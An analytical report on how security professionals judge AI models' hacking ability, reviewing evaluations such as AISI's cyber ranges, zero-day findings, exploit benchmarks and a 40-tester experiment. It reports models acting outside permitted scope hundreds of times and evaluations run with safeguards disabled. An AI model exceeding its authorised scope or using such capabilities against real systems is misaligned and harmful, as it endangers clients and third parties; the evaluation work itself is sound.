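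A penetration tester could make two errors by judging a model as they would a person. If a model misreads a simple list of open ports, the tester may conclude that the model could never chain several weaknesses into an attack, which would be a reasonable conclusion about a junior colleague. If a model writes an expert-level exploit, the tester may trust it to stay within the agreed scope, as a human expert would.

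Later experiments give mixed support for the idea that mistakes on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on a tool more than mistakes on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people a tool that drew diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of ten tasks, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for use of the tool on new tasks, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy tasks and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

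These participants saw ten results in order of difficulty and then a summary, so they understood the tool's failures better than most people do after a few prompts at work. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange patterns of error if they can learn them. For example, a tester who knows that a model always misreads one scanner's output can work around that error.

Beliefs also carry over between unrelated tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed by task, but people who finished one task with a 10-point higher estimate of its accuracy started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. So a security analyst who has found a model excellent at reports may expect too much of it when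 it investigates an alert, and a bad experience with reports could have the opposite effect.

### What people hear from others

People hear about far more models than they try. Companies that sell models benefit from impressive claims, so their announcements tend to raise expectations. Videos of failures lower expectations, and people share them because the mistakes are absurd. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that this absurdity makes viewers read too much into the mistakes. In their field experiment with a parenting chatbot, answers that no sensible person would have given reduced parents' belief in the chatbot 80% more than understandable mistakes did, even though both were equally useless.

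Conference talks often draw on first-hand experience, but they can go out of date quickly. Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, gave a keynote in early 2026 at FOSDEM, a large open-source conference. Brockmeier (2026) wrote in *Open source security in spite of AI* that Stenberg had received many poor AI-written reports of security flaws, but had also realised that models sometimes found flaws that other tools missed. A listener who concluded that most AI reports were junk would have been wrong about curl by April.

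Stenberg's change of view is unusually easy to follow because he wrote about the reports as they came in, and Willison (2026) has collected several of his statements. In May 2025 Stenberg announced that curl would ban anyone who submitted AI "slop", and said that it had not yet received one valid security report made with AI help. That autumn Joshua Rogers sent him a long list of possible problems found with a set of AI tools. Stenberg called some of them "truly awesome findings" and soon made 22 fixes. But worthless reports kept arriving, and on February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

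The reports changed in March. By late April, slop was no longer a problem, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*, even though people were using AI for almost every report. In May, Stenberg told curl's mailing list that 18 reports had come in within 24 hours, as many as used to arrive in two months. The maintainers had ended the rewards because of worthless reports, but now the volume of serious ones was wearing them out, and they took a break from vulnerability reports for all of July.

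Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, changed his view at about the same time. In 2025 he estimated that the kernel's security team received about one AI-invented report a week. He mentioned one exception, a real flaw that its finders had checked and supplied a patch for (gregkh, *Quote of the week*, LWN, 2025). In March 2026 he told a reporter that AI reports had become good about a month earlier, but he could not explain why (Vaughan-Nichols, *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*, 2026).

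People with direct evidence spread this news by word of mouth. Kroah-Hartman said that the security teams of major open-source projects talk often and informally, and that all of them were seeing the same shift, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that a poll on the social network Mastodon suggested the same shift at Firefox, git, Django and other projects. But in May, Notebookcheck reported that some Linux developers were still complaining about inaccurate and duplicate AI reports.

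The maintainers' earlier view was accurate about the reports they received, but those reports were a poor test of the models because many came from people who had not checked the model's output. Stenberg suspected in January 2024 that even a small human check would greatly improve the results. Rogers's list supports this, because it arrived months before reports in general improved. Anyone who read Stenberg's May 2025 statement as a judgment of what models could do, rather than of the reports he was receiving, would probably have underestimated the models.

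Better models and tools are the most likely common cause of the similar changes at curl and Linux, which happened at about the same time. More skilled people may also have started using them. Curl may have driven away people who submitted junk in the hope of money when it ended its rewards, but that cannot explain the change at Linux.

### When people look again

The maintainers were almost certain to notice the change because the new evidence arrived in their inboxes. Most professionals have to look for such evidence, and their beliefs can quickly become outdated if they don't.

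Suppose the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles every *d* months. If a professional forms a correct belief about this length and keeps it for *m* months, the belief will then be too low by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*). If *d* is 4 and *m* is 12, the factor is 2³ = 8, so a professional who correctly believed a year ago that models could complete one-hour tasks should now expect them to complete eight-hour tasks.

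The result is sensitive to the doubling time *d*, and researchers' estimates of *d* differ. A year-old belief is too low by a factor of 4 if the length doubles every six months, and by a factor of 16 if it doubles every three months.

The calculation also assumes that the belief was right when the person formed it. Suppose instead that an enthusiast thought models could do tasks twice as long as they really could. If *d* is 4, that belief would be right after four months and too low by a factor of 4 after a year, so the enthusiast would go from overestimating models to underestimating them without changing their mind.

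Limited access adds to the delay. If a professional last tried a model four months ago, and that model was already eight months behind the best one, they again underestimate the best model by a factor of 8. Someone who uses an old model every day can be as far behind as someone who stopped using models a year ago.

Some beliefs go out of date more slowly. The belief that models can summarise a short log file was probably right a year ago and still is. The beliefs most likely to go out of date are about tasks that were slightly too hard for models when the person last tried them. Professionals have the least reason to retry these tasks because they have already seen a model fail at them.

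An expert's opinion can also become outdated. In October 2025, Karpathy considered agents promising but far from reliable (Fortune, 2025). Six months later, he wrote that coding agents worked. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since the first was about agents in general. But a manager who had read only the first would have had an outdated view, even though it came from a good source.

Research on beliefs is also complicated by changes in the tools during a study. Ferino, Hoda and colleagues (2025), in *Walking the Tightrope of LLMs for Software Development*, interviewed 22 software practitioners, 14 of whom disagreed with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence". The tools changed over the interview period, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. One engineer described how GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had grown from "a better autocomplete" into something with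 more tools and features. The 14 people may therefore have distrusted quite different products. Ferino and colleagues recommend that researchers record which features the tools had at the time.

People who check a model again may still change their estimates too little. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. For example, a professional who thinks a model succeeds 40% of the time, and then sees a trial that justifies an estimate of 60%, might settle on about 50%. This makes people's estimates too low when models are improving, and would make them too high after an update that made a model worse.

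### What daily use reveals

Professionals who use models on real systems also learn things that tests miss. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reviews 45 findings that an AI scanner had labelled as vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it reported.

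The scanner would have scored 91% (41 out of 45) on a test that counted real defects, but 11% on one that counted vulnerabilities. Both scores would be correct, but neither would show that one of the suggested fixes was dangerous. Stenberg thought the findings were high quality but that the scanner labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. This matters to maintainers because they have to handle a vulnerability much more urgently than an ordinary bug.

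The reports people submit have a milder form of the same problem. During one week in April 2026, when Stenberg was already praising the quality of these reports, he received seven and confirmed one. Someone who knew only that AI was finding real flaws in curl might expect him to have confirmed a much higher proportion.

Experts in other fields also notice errors that outsiders miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering Systems* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged a model's answers to questions about their own papers. One question was about the first trials of a microphone array. A model developer noticed that the answer left out important information. The scientist also noticed that it gave the tests in the wrong order, an error that someone who had not been involved in the trials could hardly have spotted.

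Experts still missed some errors. A checklist of 20 kinds of error appeared to help ten more scientists find problems they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations. Daily use can therefore leave people too confident in models as well as too doubtful of them. Some effects are also hard to notice. Software developers, for example, have misjudged whether an AI tool was speeding them up.

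## What capture-the-flag tests and simulated networks show

A capture-the-flag test avoids some of these errors because the model succeeds only by finding a hidden string, so nobody has to judge whether its answer looks right. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the institute began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag tests and later to simulated networks to keep pace with the models. Other organisations test models on real software or against human players. Models improved greatly on nearly all of these tests during 2026, but the tests differ in what counts as success and in how much resistance the model meets.

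### How a test runs

Evaluators set up a small target, such as a website with a weakness, and hide a flag that the model can reach only by exploiting that weakness. They give the model a description of the task and a scaffold with tools, usually including a command line. The model then works as an agent, and a program checks any flag it submits. The run ends when the model submits the right flag or uses up its budget.

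The budget is usually a number of tokens, the short chunks of text that models process and produce. AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier puzzles and 50 million on its harder ones. A model's output is partly random, so the same model can solve a puzzle once and fail it the next time. AISI gives recent models five attempts at each puzzle and reports the average success rate, or pass rate.

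This rate is uncertain, and more attempts at the same puzzles reduce the uncertainty less than attempts at new puzzles would. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of 20 puzzles and succeeds in 70 of the 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 9 percentage points. But if the model always solves 14 of the puzzles and never solves the other six, the repeats add no information about how it would do on other puzzles of the same kind, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 20 points.

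A pass rate also differs from the chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts therefore has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten. This higher figure matters more if a criminal can keep trying unnoticed, but if the first failure alerts the victim, the pass rate matters more.

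### From beginner puzzles to expert ones

AISI's suite has 96 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the levels by the people who could typically solve them. The lowest is for someone like a data analyst, who has a technical background but knows little about security. The second is for people with roughly one to three years of security experience, the third for those with roughly three to ten, and the expert level for those with more than ten. The puzzles cover skills such as finding flaws in websites, breaking weak encryption and reverse engineering.

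In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner puzzles, and no model completed an expert one before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert puzzles.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well. According to *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*, in gentic news, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert puzzles, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview's score is four points lower than the one AISI published in April, so GPT-5.5's three-point lead is too small to show that it was better. Both models led the other two by at least 16 points, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

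### Time horizons

A pass rate depends on which puzzles the evaluators chose, so it is hard to say what a rise from 50% to 70% means. AISI also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* assigns each puzzle the time a human expert would need, then uses a model's results on all the puzzles to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per puzzle, the estimate was 16 minutes.

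AISI then fits a curve to the results of the best models at each date, assuming that the time horizon doubles at a constant rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. With any one model left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a nonprofit that estimates time horizons for software work more broadly, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

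If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, an estimate of that length that is correct today would be too low by a factor of about 6 after a year, or about 3 if the doubling time were eight months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than even the faster trend predicted, but AISI could not tell by how much because its puzzles were too short. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

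The human times are also rough, because AISI timed people on just over a third of the puzzles and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The horizon estimate applies only to tasks like those in the suite, so a model with a four-hour horizon may not be able to do everything a penetration tester does in a morning.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Each puzzle tests a narrow skill, whereas AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can put many steps together. The Last Ones, the 32-step range, has about 20 machines in four sections of a network. The model starts with access to the network and has to follow a route the designers planted. It can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit for an easy puzzle.

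In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, so the seven unsuccessful runs must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version of the same model saved after more training. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3. That difference could be chance, since a model that succeeds 45% of the time would complete three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. But the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, and no model had completed that range before.

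Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The earlier checkpoint had failed it because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so the result showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

The same problem makes it hard to test the belief that models lose track in complex environments. A model may stall at step 18 because that step needs a skill it lacks, or because it has forgotten a password it found at step 6. AISI points out that the number of steps completed doesn't show which explanation is right.

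Both ranges lacked the defenders and defensive software that make most real networks harder to attack, and a model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next ranges were harder. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route through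 it, so a model has to find one they did not intend.

AISI published the results for three OpenAI models on December 1, 2026.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, but a typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) warns against comparing the five hours with the five months it took to build the simulated network, since building a network is a different task from breaking into it.

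GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which is strong evidence that it is reliable on that network. If its true success rate there were below about 74%, it would have had less than a 2.5% chance of succeeding in all 12. Because every run used the same network, the results show much less about how many other networks of similar difficulty the model could break into.

The result also bears on whether models lose track. Suppose that an attack needs 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and that each step has the same chance of eventually succeeding. To complete 74% of attacks, a model would have to succeed at 99% of steps, counting those that take several tries. GPT-6.2 Astra kept a complicated task going in every run, typically for 15 hours. A tester who believes that models lose track could still hold that belief, but would now have to qualify it by saying that a client's network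 has more to keep track of.

AISI was also struck by how the models got in, and Thesis9 quotes it as calling the work "original and experimental security research". The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. This is evidence against the belief that models can only repeat attacks they have read about, though a model can find a new route through a network by combining familiar types of weakness.

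Thesis9 also lists several limits that AISI itself stated:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking.
- The range had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding. The test therefore could not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively began with a foothold inside the network.
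- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in, but also less to search through.

AISI meant to test both breaking into the network and moving around inside it, but because of the foothold, the result is mostly evidence about moving around inside. The foothold was not enough by itself, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same one and failed every time. In the next version, AISI plans to test the two skills separately, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

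A criminal with an ordinary account would have had a much harder time than AISI, which tested Astra without safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the result without safeguards is more relevant to a company that wants to know what an attacker could do with a stolen or unrestricted model of this kind.

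### A floor and not a ceiling

Thesis9 reports that AISI wants people to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A successful run proves that a model can do the task under the test's conditions, but the model may also be able to do harder tasks. Every completed run by the two Astra models succeeded, so the Zero Energy results don't show how much more secure a network would have to be to stop them. The two models can be ranked on Zero Energy by speed and cost, but not by success rate.

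Failures are weaker evidence than successes. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Tests on The Last Ones support this, because models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI found that recent models gained the most from larger token budgets.

The floor applies to what the models can do in a test like this one, not to *f*, their performance in real work. More effort by the testers could raise the evaluation result *e*, but a model can still do worse on a live network than in the test. For example, a security team might notice the agent in its second hour and disconnect the machine it is using. The floor therefore does not imply that real companies are at least as easy to break into as Zero Energy.

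### Finding flaws in real software

AISI's networks are simulations, so their designers may have made them easier than they realised. FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, avoids this problem by using current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. The model gets a goal that a program can verify, such as running a command on a database server. Nobody has planted a weakness, so the model may have to find a zero-day, a weakness that even the product's maker doesn't know about.

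Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). OpenAI worked with Irregular on the tests.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty levels are predictions, and they were not very accurate below the top level. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. This fits Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that a problem's difficulty for people poorly predicts its difficulty for a model.

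GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during the tests, which, like the Linux flaw that o3 found, show that models can find bugs that weren't already known. One was a memory error in a widely used open-source database that let the model run its own commands on the server. Another let an app on an up-to-date mobile device change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. A third was in a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines whatever a web page runs, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary user's browser.

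Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on ten longer attack scenarios. Its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it completed nine of the ten at least once. For the same runs, "nine out of ten" alone would give a much more favourable impression than "59%".

GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's shorter evasion (avoiding detection) challenges, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It scored 100% on the other two groups of shorter challenges. Zero Energy had nobody watching for intruders, so a model that was poor at evasion could still have solved it every time. Together, these results suggest that tests without defenders may exaggerate how much more dangerous the newer model is to an organisation that monitors its network well.

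The tests also bear on OpenAI's rating of the models. Under its safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish on hardened targets, meaning systems whose owners have taken extra steps to protect them. AISI said that Zero Energy supported the rating, and its result fits the second condition. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, which counts against the first. People who disagree about the "Critical" rating may therefore be thinking of different conditions, or of different standards for what counts as hardened.

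Scores on real flaws also depend on how old the flaws are. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards exploiting each one. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 100% on the benchmark, but 39.0% on a version that uses only vulnerabilities from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. In either case, the 39% is more relevant to a security team that wants to know how soon attackers could exploit a newly announced flaw.

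### The same test a year apart

Most comparisons over time use different tests, because evaluators replace those that have become too easy, but the security company Forescout repeated a test. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* (2026) describes both rounds. In 2025, 55% of the 50 models Forescout tried failed basic tasks in finding vulnerabilities, and 93% failed to develop an exploit. Even the best needed a lot of human help. In 2026, every model completed both tasks in finding vulnerabilities, and half wrote a simple exploit without help. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also completed a harder exploit task.

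Not all of the improvement came from the models. In 2025 Forescout used them as chatbots, whereas in 2026 they worked as agents that could run commands and analysis tools. The comparison shows how much better the available products had become, but not how much of the change was due to the scaffold. Forescout could have separated the effect of the models from that of the scaffold by also testing the new models as chatbots. The combined change is still the right measure for Forescout's question, which was what a person with little experience could do with AI.

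Forescout's researchers also used models to examine OpenNDS, a program that controls the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. They found four new vulnerabilities, including one that people had missed in an earlier manual review. But every model they tried on it raised a false alarm in at least one run. The benchmark tasks had known answers, so a model that reported ten flaws and was right about one could still pass. On OpenNDS, somebody had to check each claim, as Stenberg and his colleagues had to do with curl.

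### Models that anyone can download

Most of the models with the best results are closed, which means people can use them only through the developer, who can refuse requests and ban users. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and users can remove many of its safeguards. Defenders can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to estimate how long they have before criminals can use an ability freely.

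AISI estimated this gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On AISI's puzzles, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repeated runs do not help if the model always gets stuck at the same place.

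Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, followed in July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs and reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 runs.

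About three months after AISI announced that a model had completed The Last Ones for the first time, Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish its weights, had completed it too, though less reliably. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A company with a small, weakly protected network could no longer count on the big American developers' restrictions to keep criminals from using models to carry out such attacks.

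Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but the benchmark gives partial credit for intermediate stages, such as making the program crash. An attacker who needs a working exploit has to reach the last stage, running their own code on the target. Kimi K3 didn't reach it in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it in 20 on average.

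UK AISI and CAISI call their assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of the model's overall ability on ExploitBench alone. The model may therefore have been better or worse at other kinds of security work than it appeared.

### Agents against human teams

Unlike these tests, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people working on the same tasks at the same time. The researchers held a 24-hour capture-the-flag competition at a university with 17 challenges written for the event, so no model could have seen the solutions. Of the 95 people who took part, 41 joined the study and used a chat assistant that gave access to various models. Meanwhile, the researchers ran agents on the same challenges without human help,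 pairing four scaffolds with three Claude models.

The best of the 12 combinations cost $96.32 and earned 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. The model limited what any scaffold could achieve, and all the scaffolds did about equally badly with weaker models. Agents with better models did best when they could plan over a long period and use interactive tools freely.

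After the competition, people who had used the assistant expected AI to solve fewer challenges than they had beforehand, and they trusted its output less, especially if they knew a lot about such competitions. They complained of faulty reasoning, invented details and code that did not run. Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 of their messages and concluded that poor prompts and missing context were often a bigger obstacle than the model's reasoning. Agents largely avoided this problem because they chose their own prompts and ran their own commands.

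The participants had seen a chatbot fail at tasks that an agent could do, so they may have been right about the assistant but become less accurate about what models could do. Most of the penetration testers Yu and colleagues surveyed used agents, so they cannot have made quite the same mistake.

The result is also some evidence against the belief that models can only assist. The test is indirect because the students had a different tool and were mostly beginners. Of the 41 in the study, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a competition. The researchers also picked the best of 12 combinations after seeing the scores, which overstates how well the agents would do if a team had to choose one combination in advance. Still, several of the challenges were close to the level of the leading professional competitions, and the agent did better than all but one of the teams.

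### The tests and the five beliefs

The table compares the tests with the recurring beliefs of security professionals. The belief about judgement and scope barely appears in it because none of the tests scored whether a model stayed within an authorised scope. Of the results here, only Forescout's false alarms bear on judgement.

| Test | What counts as success | Latest result | Defences present | Belief it bears on |
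|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert puzzles | Finding the flag | GPT-5.5: 71.4% of attempts | None responding | Models solve puzzles, not real networks (which already grants high scores) |
| The Last Ones | Completing all 32 steps | Best public model by July 2026: 7 of 10 runs | No defenders or defensive software | Models lose track in complex environments |
| Cooling Tower | Completing the attack | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs | No defenders or defensive software | Models lose track in complex environments |
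| Zero Energy | Obtaining an administrator's password hash | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs | Automated controls, but nobody responding | Models assist but do not work alone; models lose track |
| FrontierCyber | Reaching a set goal on a real product | GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 challenges | The product's own protections, with some switched off | Models recognise only known kinds of weakness |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards running code through a known flaw | GPT-6 Astra: 100%, but 39.0% on recent flaws | None responding | Models recognise only known kinds of weakness |
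| Forescout's repeated test | Finding a flaw or writing a working exploit | All 2026 models found the flaws; two wrote the harder exploit | None responding | Models assist but do not work alone; judgement needs a person |
| University competition | Points for flags | Best agent: 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place | None responding | Models assist but do not work alone |

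## Why test results and real security work differ

A penetration tester has to decide during the job what to look for, what counts as proof, what is off limits, how much a finding matters, what to tell the client and how to deal with defenders. The designers of a capture-the-flag test settle these questions beforehand. Most of these differences make the test easier than the job, so they widen the transfer gap. A few make the test harder, so a model can fail it and still be useful at work.

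### What a test settles in advance

A player in a capture-the-flag test knows that there is a flag and that some weakness leads to it. A security tester doesn't know whether a client's system has ten serious flaws or none, and may have to search millions of lines of code for them, as Include Security points out. Knowing that a flaw exists is a strong hint, which makes the test easier than real work. But the test is harder in one way, because only the intended flaw counts. A security tester who can't break into a client's newest server can try the neglected one next to it.

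Puzzles can also require skills that the job rarely does. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 19 papers on AI hacking tools and notes that reverse engineering and writing exploits matter to security researchers, while most penetration testers look for configuration mistakes and known flaws. A model that is bad at the hardest puzzles may therefore still do much of a tester's work well.

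Capture-the-flag tests are easier than real security work in one way, because finding the flag immediately proves that an attack worked. An agent can try a hundred ideas and submit the one that succeeded, whereas a professional tester has to decide which suspicions to report. But the tests are harder in another way, because an agent that almost reaches the flag usually scores nothing, while a tester can report a serious weakness without fully exploiting it.

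Without flags, evaluators have to score the findings. Conde, Mendes and colleagues, most of whom work at Ethiack, a company that sells security testing, propose a method in *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026). A language model compares each finding with a list of known flaws, and an algorithm then pairs findings with flaws so that each flaw counts only once. Suppose a target has four known flaws and an agent submits five findings. Three describe the same flaw, one describes another, and the last matches nothing on the list. The agent gets credit for two flaws, so its precision (the share of findings that earn credit) is 2/5 and its recall (the share of known flaws it found) is 2/4.

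Nobody knows every flaw in a realistic target, so a finding counted as a false alarm may be a real flaw missing from the list. If an expert confirms that the unmatched finding is real, the list grows to five flaws, and precision and recall both become 3/5. Conde and colleagues therefore want experts to review unmatched findings regularly and update the list.

Test puzzles are easier than real security work in three ways. A puzzle usually runs in isolation, so no off-limits systems are within reach. Its points are fixed, so the player doesn't have to judge how much a flaw could harm the client. It also requires no report, though this difference may inflate models' results the least, since the security staff whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought report writing was one of the more feasible uses for a model.

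Most tests also lack defenders who react. In every testbed that Happe and Cito reviewed, players worked through separate tasks without opposition. This makes the tests easier, but how much that matters depends on what the results are used for. A client may ask its security team to let a penetration tester through, so the lack of defenders matters more when the results are used to judge what a criminal could do. Real targets can also break. EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows, often fails and sometimes crashes the machine, which the tester then can't use to get further.

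### An experiment with 40 testers

Alongside their survey, Yu and colleagues ran an experiment that left most of these questions open. They paired 40 people, mainly by their experience of penetration testing. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use the coding agent Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. Each participant had eight hours to test an identical copy of a network, knowing only an entry address and which parts they had permission to attack. From outside, they could reach only an outer zone of public services, because three internal networks lay behind a firewall.

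Experts checked every reported finding against the evidence and scored it from 1 point, for information with no demonstrated impact, to 8 points, for complete control of a machine. The researchers also ran the model once on its own, with the same network, permissions and time.

| Measure | 20 people without a model | 20 people with a model | Model alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
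| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Obtained a finding on an internal machine | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Actions outside the permitted scope | 8 in total | 505 in total | 73 |

The person with the model scored higher and had more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs. Because the model was assigned at random, it almost certainly caused most of the difference. But the best score, 158, came from someone working without the model, and the best assisted score was 135. The median unaided score was only 13, so a few very good people raised the unaided average.

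Using the model also made people's attacks more alike. Of the 13 assisted people who reached internal machines, 12 got in through the same application. Two unaided people got in through the network's gateway, but no assisted person did. The unaided group made 16 findings that the assisted group missed, one of them critical, while the assisted group made 58 that the unaided group missed. A client who could hire only one group should therefore still have chosen the assisted one.

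Working alone, the model outscored the average person in both groups but never got past the outer zone. It kept examining a website program where it was finding many flaws. When one participant's model stalled in the same program, the participant moved it to another application and got into the internal network. Another participant got a response that no options were left, told the model to keep looking, and got in. A third accepted a similar response and stopped. In this experiment, people seem to have helped most by deciding where to spend the time.

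The belief that models assist but do not work alone would be wrong if an agent did as well by itself as with a skilled tester. Here the agent found more weaknesses than the average assisted person, but most assisted people got further. An evaluator who counted weaknesses would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who counted internal machines reached.

The evidence about the model alone is limited, though, because it comes from one run. Even a model that reached an internal machine in half its runs would have a 50% chance of failing in any single run.

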